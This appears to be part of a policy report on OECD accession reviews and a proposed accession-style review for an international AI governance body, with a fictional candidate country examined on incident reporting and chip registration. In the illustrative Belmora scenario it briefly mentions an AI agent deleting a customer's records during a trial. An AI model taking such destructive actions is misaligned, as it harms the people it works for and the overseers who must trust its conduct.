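- **Japan** (joined 1964) considered its shipping industry to be in crisis and did not want to open it to foreign competition. It agreed to phase out its restrictions when it became clear that refusing would delay accession.
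- **South Korea** (joined 1996) faced demands for changes to its labour law that did not appear in any OECD agreement. The Council delayed its decision when the government's proposal was late, then accepted a letter promising reform.
- **Mexico** (joined 1994) passed an investment law that went beyond its commitments under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). However, it had already signed NAFTA before the OECD negotiations began, and the government was already liberalising the economy.

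Japan's case is the most persuasive because the government had a clear reason to refuse and changed its position in order to join. Davis used parliamentary debates and accounts from the time for Japan, and interviews with officials for South Korea. Such evidence can show why a government acted, although politicians may blame the OECD for a reform they wanted anyway.

South Korea's experience is also a warning about rapid reform. The country opened to short-term foreign loans while bank supervision was still weak, and a financial crisis followed within a year of accession. Davis does not attribute the crisis to any single cause. The government had chosen the order of the reforms, and OECD members had pressed it to go further.

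*Institutional Structures of Latin American Countries for Accession and Participation* (Tasquetto, Fernandes and Azevedo, 2025) compares how Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica organised their accession. The comparison is useful for a government planning its own bid, but all four countries joined, so it cannot show whether they would have made the same reforms outside the OECD.

### Trade, investment and growth

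Researchers have also looked for economic effects. Davis cites a 2005 study in which Andrew Rose found that OECD membership increased trade between two countries by more than 50% on average. Davis and Joanne Gowa later found that membership had a large effect on imports, almost half that of EU membership.

Davis and Gowa tried to address selection by controlling for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for conditions in each importing and exporting country in each year, so a general cut in tariffs should not appear as an effect of OECD membership. But relations between a candidate and existing members may improve for political reasons just before it joins, as they did in Eastern Europe after the Cold War. The controls cannot fully separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of membership.

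The evidence on growth is less encouraging. Vieira and four colleagues used the synthetic control method to compare Chile and Mexico after accession with artificial economies, each built from data on similar countries to match the real country's path before accession. They found no significant difference in economic performance, according to the abstract in Unassuming Economist's *Examining the benefits of Brazil joining the OECD*.

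This method accounts for selection better than a simple comparison of members and non-members, because the artificial country starts from a similar position. It works less well if the effects begin before the chosen date, and candidates make many of their reforms before they join, so some of the benefit could already be in the earlier data. Mexico joined the OECD in the same year that it entered NAFTA and suffered a currency crisis, which makes its result hard to interpret. The study gives governments a reason to doubt promises of faster growth, but it does not test whether committees change laws.

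When Mexico and South Korea joined the OECD, borrowing became cheaper for them because international banking rules did not require banks to hold capital against loans to OECD governments. Regulators changed those rules in 2004, so countries that join now do not receive the same automatic benefit. Candidates still hope that investors will treat membership as a sign of quality.

None of these studies compares reforms that a committee requested with similar reforms it did not request. A researcher could do this within one country by listing the bills before parliament when the reviews began and recording which ones a committee had requested. If the requested bills passed much sooner than the others, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the government's general enthusiasm for reform. The main obstacle is that most committee letters are confidential.

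### How to check a claimed effect

Readers can check many individual claims about what the reviews changed without a statistical model. For example, the Trade Committee asked Colombia to abolish a rule that required owners to scrap an old truck before registering a new one. The rule limited sales of imported vehicles.

1. **Find the written demand.** The OECD's summary for 2023 gives the Trade Committee's terms: Colombia had to end the scheme by the end of 2018 and remove additional fees on heavier trucks. A minister's statement that "the OECD requires this" is not enough. In Bulgaria's competition law, for instance, only some of the changes carried out OECD recommendations.

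2. **Compare the dates.** Colombia issued the decree that ended the scheme in 2016, while it was a candidate, and the scheme closed on 26 June 2019. The decree came at the right time for accession to have influenced it. The closure was almost six months late and came after the invitation, when the committee had less leverage.

3. **Ask whether the government had planned the change anyway.** Look for earlier bills, election promises, EU obligations and court rulings. Colombian truck owners wanted to keep the scheme because it limited competition, and they had held a long strike in 2016. The government therefore had a political reason to leave it alone, which makes outside pressure a more likely explanation.

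4. **Look for results since the change.** Registrations of new heavy trucks rose from 963 in 2018 to 2,827 in 2019. This is good evidence that the market opened, though some buyers had probably postponed purchases until the scheme ended. Figures for several later years would show whether the increase lasted.

The truck rule passes all four checks reasonably well. Chile's law on company liability does very well on the first three but poorly on the fourth. Romania's 100 legal acts cannot pass even the first until someone publishes a list of the acts and the committee that requested each one.

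## Designing a similar review for an AI governance body

Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for an AI governance body that would admit countries as the OECD does, with expert committees that examine national law and demand changes before governments vote. But researchers have proposed several parts of such a system, and some of these proposals borrow from organisations that check countries more strictly than the OECD.

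### The closest published proposals

The closest proposal to an OECD accession review is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It describes an International AI Organization that would assess and certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. The organization would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and whether its authorities could reliably enforce them. The OECD similarly assesses whether a candidate is willing and able to implement its instruments.

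One possible standard would require a certified country to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. Participating countries could ban imports of AI products from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting chips to them. A country that failed the review could therefore lose trade, whereas an OECD candidate that fails loses only the prospect of membership.

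Trager and colleagues took part of their method from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its reviewers examine a country's laws and assess its results against 11 outcomes, so a country with excellent laws can still do badly. But the plan has no specialist committees that must each approve a country, and it doesn't give each candidate its own list of reforms to complete before a vote.

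*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of monitoring compliance by how intrusive they are. Self-reporting is the least intrusive, followed by audits of governments, which FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping already carry out. Inspections of large data centres would be more intrusive than either. An OECD-style review would count as an audit of governments. Ho and colleagues left the question of admission open because they thought it unclear which procedures would be legitimate and effective and would also attract the countries that matter most.

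In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggested that only countries with internationally certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips.

Existing AI bodies choose their members in other ways. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that frameworks with restricted membership adopted the rules of older organisations, which select countries by economic status or region. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted 15 AI bodies and agreements by their conditions of entry. Their categories include shared values, capability, region and openness to every state, but not an examination of a country's AI laws.

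Some people already treat OECD accession as a test of AI policy. In May, Torres and Llewellyn (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Indonesia's approach to AI one of the most visible tests of its commitments as a candidate. But they focused on transparent rules and open markets, and a country could meet those criteria without being able to stop the release of a dangerous AI system.

The roadmap below is an illustration that combines the published proposals with the OECD's procedure. No government or researcher has proposed it in this form.

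### An illustrative roadmap

Members of a hypothetical AI governance body share safety test results, warn one another about incidents and sell one another advanced chips. A country that wants to join submits a self-assessment, and six panels of regulators and technical specialists review it. The members then vote. Admission requires only a three-quarters majority, so that one government cannot block a candidate over an unrelated dispute, as Israel could block Indonesia at the OECD.

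| Panel | Standard | Evidence requested | Required before entry | Left for later reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | A public authority can stop the training or release of a frontier model | The statute, past orders and a timed emergency exercise | A law that gives the authority this power | How the courts have handled appeals |
| Model evaluation | Independent specialists test frontier models before release | Full reports of at least two tests, with methods and raw results | A legal right of access to unreleased models | A national testing laboratory |
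| Incident reporting | Developers report serious incidents quickly and the regulator acts on them | The log of reports and the regulator's response to each | A legal deadline for reports, with penalties | Automatic exchange of reports with other members |
| Security of model weights | Protection matches what a thief could do with the model | Results of simulated attacks by outside testers | A minimum security level for every frontier developer | Protection against the most capable state attackers |
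| Large computing facilities | The regulator knows who owns advanced chips and who uses them for large training runs | The chip register, import records and electricity use | Compulsory registration and a right to inspect | Remote checks on individual chips |
| Independence of the regulator | Neither ministers nor developers decide individual cases | Budgets, dismissal rules and records of overruled decisions | Protection of the regulator's head from dismissal over a decision | Figures on staff who move to or from developers |

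Changes that need equipment, staff or experience can wait until after a country joins, but those that parliament could make with a short amendment have to come before entry. The OECD's bribery group let Bulgaria postpone two such amendments, but Colombia's overdue environmental reports show how little pressure remains once a country has joined.

The panel on legal power would have some choice about how much to demand. Belfield describes a gradual path in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe, which nuclear plant operators already have to provide. The panel need not require approval in advance, but it should insist that the regulator can stop a run, because a regulator that receives an alarming safety case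 and can only object in writing offers little protection.

The panel would also have to check which models the law covers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 define the general-purpose AI they regulate. Fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical trigger. A developer can argue for months about whether a description fits its model, but the amount of computation used in a training run is recorded. A number alone would miss a small model with dangerous abilities, so the panel could ask for both a numerical trigger and a power to add individual models.

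The British and American AI safety institutes have jointly tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites as evidence that public bodies can audit developers. Few candidates could build an institute of that quality before joining. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, the international organisation would monitor companies for any state that asked, while the state remained responsible for penalties. The panel could accept this borrowed expertise if the candidate's regulator had a legal right to access the model and staff who understood the results.

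Entry requirements are hardest to set for security. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached even the third, which should stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees. Requiring the fifth level would then have excluded every country with a frontier developer, so the roadmap starts with a minimum. Stronger security is the riskiest requirement to postpone, because nobody can take back stolen weights. The panel could reduce the risk by setting a higher minimum for models that have shown dangerous abilities in tests.

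### A fictional candidate before two panels

Belmora is an invented country with a medium-sized economy. One local company trains general-purpose models, and a foreign cloud provider runs a large data centre near the capital. Until recently, Belmora's only AI rules were in its banking and online safety laws. This is realistic, since a quarter of the instruments in the study of 20 middle powers govern a single sector.

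**Belmora passes the review of incident reporting.** Its law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. The law has been in force for 14 months when the panel meets, far longer than Bulgaria's new competition law had been when the OECD finished reviewing it. The regulator's log contains 11 reports, and the regulator asked the company further questions about nine of them within a week. It has fined the company once for reporting late.

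Panel members then interview the company's engineers without government officials or company managers present. One engineer mentions a twelfth incident, in which an AI agent deleted a customer's records during a trial. The company had classed it as an ordinary software fault. The regulator agrees that its guidance was unclear and rewrites it within three weeks.

In an exercise on a Friday evening, the panel also sends a simulated report that someone has copied the company's model weights. The duty officer reaches the company's head of security in 40 minutes and the minister's office in two hours. The panel gives a favourable opinion and asks Belmora to connect its log to the members' shared system within a year.

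The interview revealed an incident that was not in the log, but only because an engineer was willing to talk. The exercise is more dependable, and it also works for a country that has never had a serious incident.

The committee sent back Belmora's section on large computing facilities. Belmora's register lists 18,000 advanced chips, all at the data centre near the capital, but export records from other members show that companies have shipped 26,000 to the country. Belmora's law requires registration only for sites with more than 10,000 chips. Officials assume that the other 8,000 are in smaller sites but can't say where.

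The panel can estimate how much the missing chips matter. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a plausible round figure for recent hardware, together they could perform 8 × 10¹⁸. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that several governments had adopted for closer scrutiny when Belfield wrote, would take about 145 days, so an undeclared frontier run is possible.

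The chair writes to Belmora, demanding that it lower the registration threshold to 1,000 chips, make companies report every sale or transfer, and let the regulator enter a site without notice. The chair also suggests asking the electricity companies for help. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 8,000 of them in one place would use about 11 megawatts, which a supplier would notice.

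Parliament passes the amendments in five months. When Belmora returns to the panel, inspectors have found 7,300 of the chips at six sites and 700 are still missing. Those 700 would need about four and a half years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the panel could reasonably accept the gap and ask for a further report. But they could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, which Trager and colleagues used as an example of a threshold, in 17 days. Whether Belmora passes therefore depends on the threshold, which the body has to keep under review.

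### Reviews that take longer than the technology

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Romania's unfinished OECD reviews have lasted almost 54 months, long enough for about 15 doublings at that rate. The actual number is lower because progress was slower for part of that period. Still, any model that a panel examined at the start of such a review would be obsolete by the end.

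Having six panels instead of 25 would save less time than one might expect. With fewer panels, there is less chance that one will hold up the rest. But the OECD's committees already work in parallel, and the Digital Policy Committee alone took 29 months to review Romania. Much of the delay in other countries' reviews came from waiting for parliaments to pass laws, which a shorter roadmap would not speed up.

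Provisional entry is a better fix. After passing the panels on legal power and incident reporting, Belmora could attend meetings, receive warnings and join tests, but without a vote or the right to import chips. The OECD already does something similar for the Global Partnership on AI, whose applicants may take part in meetings while members consider their applications. Belmora's provisional status would end after 18 months unless it had passed the other four panels. Members might keep extending the deadline for a friendly government. Withholding the right to import chips until full entry gives the candidate a reason to finish the review.

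Time limits in AI reviews need to be much shorter than in other fields. According to a summary by AMLP Forum, FATF's current procedures set a six-year cycle of evaluations and give countries three years to correct key deficiencies. At METR's rate, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double ten times in three years.

The objection also applies much more to some panels than to others. A power to stop a release and an independent regulator remain useful however capable the model is, but test methods and security levels go out of date quickly. The body could therefore let opinions on evaluation and security expire after one year and the others after five.

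### Checking what a developer trains

The kinds of evidence OECD committees use could show whether Belmora's regulator is competent, but they couldn't confirm that the company had trained only the models it declared, because the regulator might not know either. In 2026 the OECD presented a revised framework for developers' reports under the G7's Hiroshima process, which should make it easier to compare companies, but a company that wanted to hide a training run could still omit it from its report.

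The solution is to add inspection to peer review. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what work it is doing, which protects commercial secrets. The auditor therefore can't tell training from ordinary service to customers and has to compare the answers with the operator's usage reports. On-site inspectors could check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

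Methods for verifying AI development still need work. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) listed reliable verification as a subject for future research. A body that started today would have to rely mainly on chip records, electricity data and site visits.

Governments may also suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Trager and colleagues note that some states are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to discover technological secrets. Trager and colleagues would normally leave the inspection of companies to national regulators, but a national regulator has a credibility problem. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency to a lift inspection company and said people would be less reassured by a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift.

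As a workable compromise, the national regulator could carry out the inspection while observers from two other members watched. The observers would choose the site that morning and report whether the regulator's findings matched the register. They would not need to see any code. A government could still hide an entire facility, but it would have to obtain thousands of chips without leaving a trace in the exporters' records. That is difficult while only a few companies make the chips, and it would become easier if production spread.

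Inspecting training runs also does not cover what people do with a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies the monitoring of financial transactions as the closest parallel to monitoring models in use. Criminals can move money through another country or an informal network, and the financial system can deal with this only because governments have built FATF, its mutual evaluations and the Egmont Group, which links national financial intelligence units. An AI body could link incident-reporting offices in a similar way, so that a user banned by one country's developers could not simply move to another's.

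### Standards that are new or missing

An AI governance body would have far fewer standards to review candidates against than the OECD has. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, November 2024) found that no standards existed for the quality of tests on general-purpose models, although EU law already required such tests. The OECD's AI Recommendation is too general to fill the gap.

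An evaluation panel can begin without a full set of standards. Paskov and colleagues proposed four qualities of a good evaluation: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The panel could test reproducibility by asking two laboratories to examine the same model separately. If one found that the model could help with a cyberattack and the other did not, Belmora would have to explain the difference before anyone relied on either result. Outcome tests like FATF's can also substitute for missing standards. The panel can ask whether a regulator has ever stopped an unsafe release, without prescribing how the regulator should do so.

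The body would also have to update its standards during reviews, as the OECD does. Another method is to word a standard like the OECD's AI Recommendation, which calls for safeguards "consistent with the state of the art". The requirement can then rise without an amendment, but each panel has to decide what the state of the art is, so a candidate can't prepare for the standard before the panel defines it.

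A fairer method would be to publish a dated list every six months. Each panel would use the list in force when it opened its review, and a short check before the vote would cover anything added since. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar technique to compare seven countries and the European Union, assessing a dated collection of official instruments for each jurisdiction instead of one prominent law. With such a collection, a panel could see which rules had changed since its last meeting. The panel would still need cases and exercises, because official documents show only whether a country is ready to apply its rules.

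Panels can take questions from published indexes but should choose them carefully. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries in tiers, and a country must meet all six conditions to reach the top tier for cross-border arrangements. For international participation, it counts whether a country takes part in joint evaluations and whether it has hosted an AI summit since 2024. Joint evaluations are relevant to entry because they give a regulator practice with real models, but hosting a summit is weak evidence of how a country supervises its developers.

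### Making entry worth the reforms

A new AI body would lack the prestige that attracts candidates to the OECD, so it would have to offer something more concrete.

Published proposals contain several candidates for the reward:

- **Chips.** Belfield would reserve the most advanced ones for countries with certified regulation.
- **Markets.** Trager and colleagues would let countries refuse AI products from uncertified jurisdictions. They cite research which found that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.
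- **Models.** Ho and colleagues suggest a shared project that would give participants access to advanced AI.

At their summit in June 2026, G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). If such a scheme went ahead, a panel review would be a more defensible way to choose the partners than private bargaining between leaders.

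Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries whose own laws ban trade with uncertified countries. Enforcement would then happen by default, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would have to change its law first. But the arrangement depends on a few large markets, and if one of them left, others might follow.

Rewards of this kind work best on countries that need to import AI, and have much less effect on the United States, which has the leading developers and chip designers. China has proposed its own organisation, WAICO, which would be open to any sovereign state without a test of its values and would concentrate on development. In June 2026, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for its formal structure, so it was not yet much of a rival. But a government that disliked Belmora's three new obligations on chips might prefer a body that imposed none.

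Offering money and expertise could make the stricter body more attractive to poorer countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the assistance programmes of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization as models. There is also a good precedent in aviation, where experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials in Kyrgyzstan after a UN audit in 2016 found a serious safety problem there. An AI body that sent engineers to help a candidate build its chip register would get better information and gain the country's goodwill. However, it should use different people for the assessment, to avoid the OECD's habit of letting the same staff help with a reform and report on it.

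### Reviewing the founders

The OECD's 20 founding members never went through an accession review. This has done limited damage in fields such as competition policy, where other countries often modeled their laws on the founders'. Exempting founders would be a serious flaw in an AI body, because its founders would probably include the countries that produce the most capable models. If it examined Belmora's 26,000 chips but exempted a founder with millions, it would miss most of what it should be reviewing.

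The FATF shows that an organization can review its existing members. In February 2026 its plenary discussed evaluations of three of them, Austria, Italy and Singapore. The FATF (2026) also added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea to its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which commits them to an action plan with deadlines. An AI body could go further and treat every founder as a provisional member, with no vote on outside candidates, until all six panels had approved it.

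Somebody would still have to examine the first country. The founders could draw lots to decide the order of review, and each panel could include specialists from countries that had not yet applied. Those specialists would have a reason to be strict, since they would expect the same treatment later. The first reviews would be clumsy, so the panels should repeat them after two years, when they have more experience.

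The harder problem is that a powerful country may refuse to be examined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* concludes that an effective agreement has to include the United States and China. Offering such countries influence over the governance body could encourage them to accept review. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. A reserved seat should not exempt a country from review, because the countries holding these seats would have the most to inspect.

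If neither the United States nor China accepted, a smaller group could begin without them. Trager and colleagues think this may be necessary to reach any agreement soon, while Ho and colleagues warn that clubs can make it harder to bring in other countries later. The group could lower that risk by publishing its panels' questions and inviting American and Chinese regulators to observe from the first review. It would have no authority over most frontier training, so in its early years it could protect its members mainly by deciding whose models and data centres to allow on their territory.
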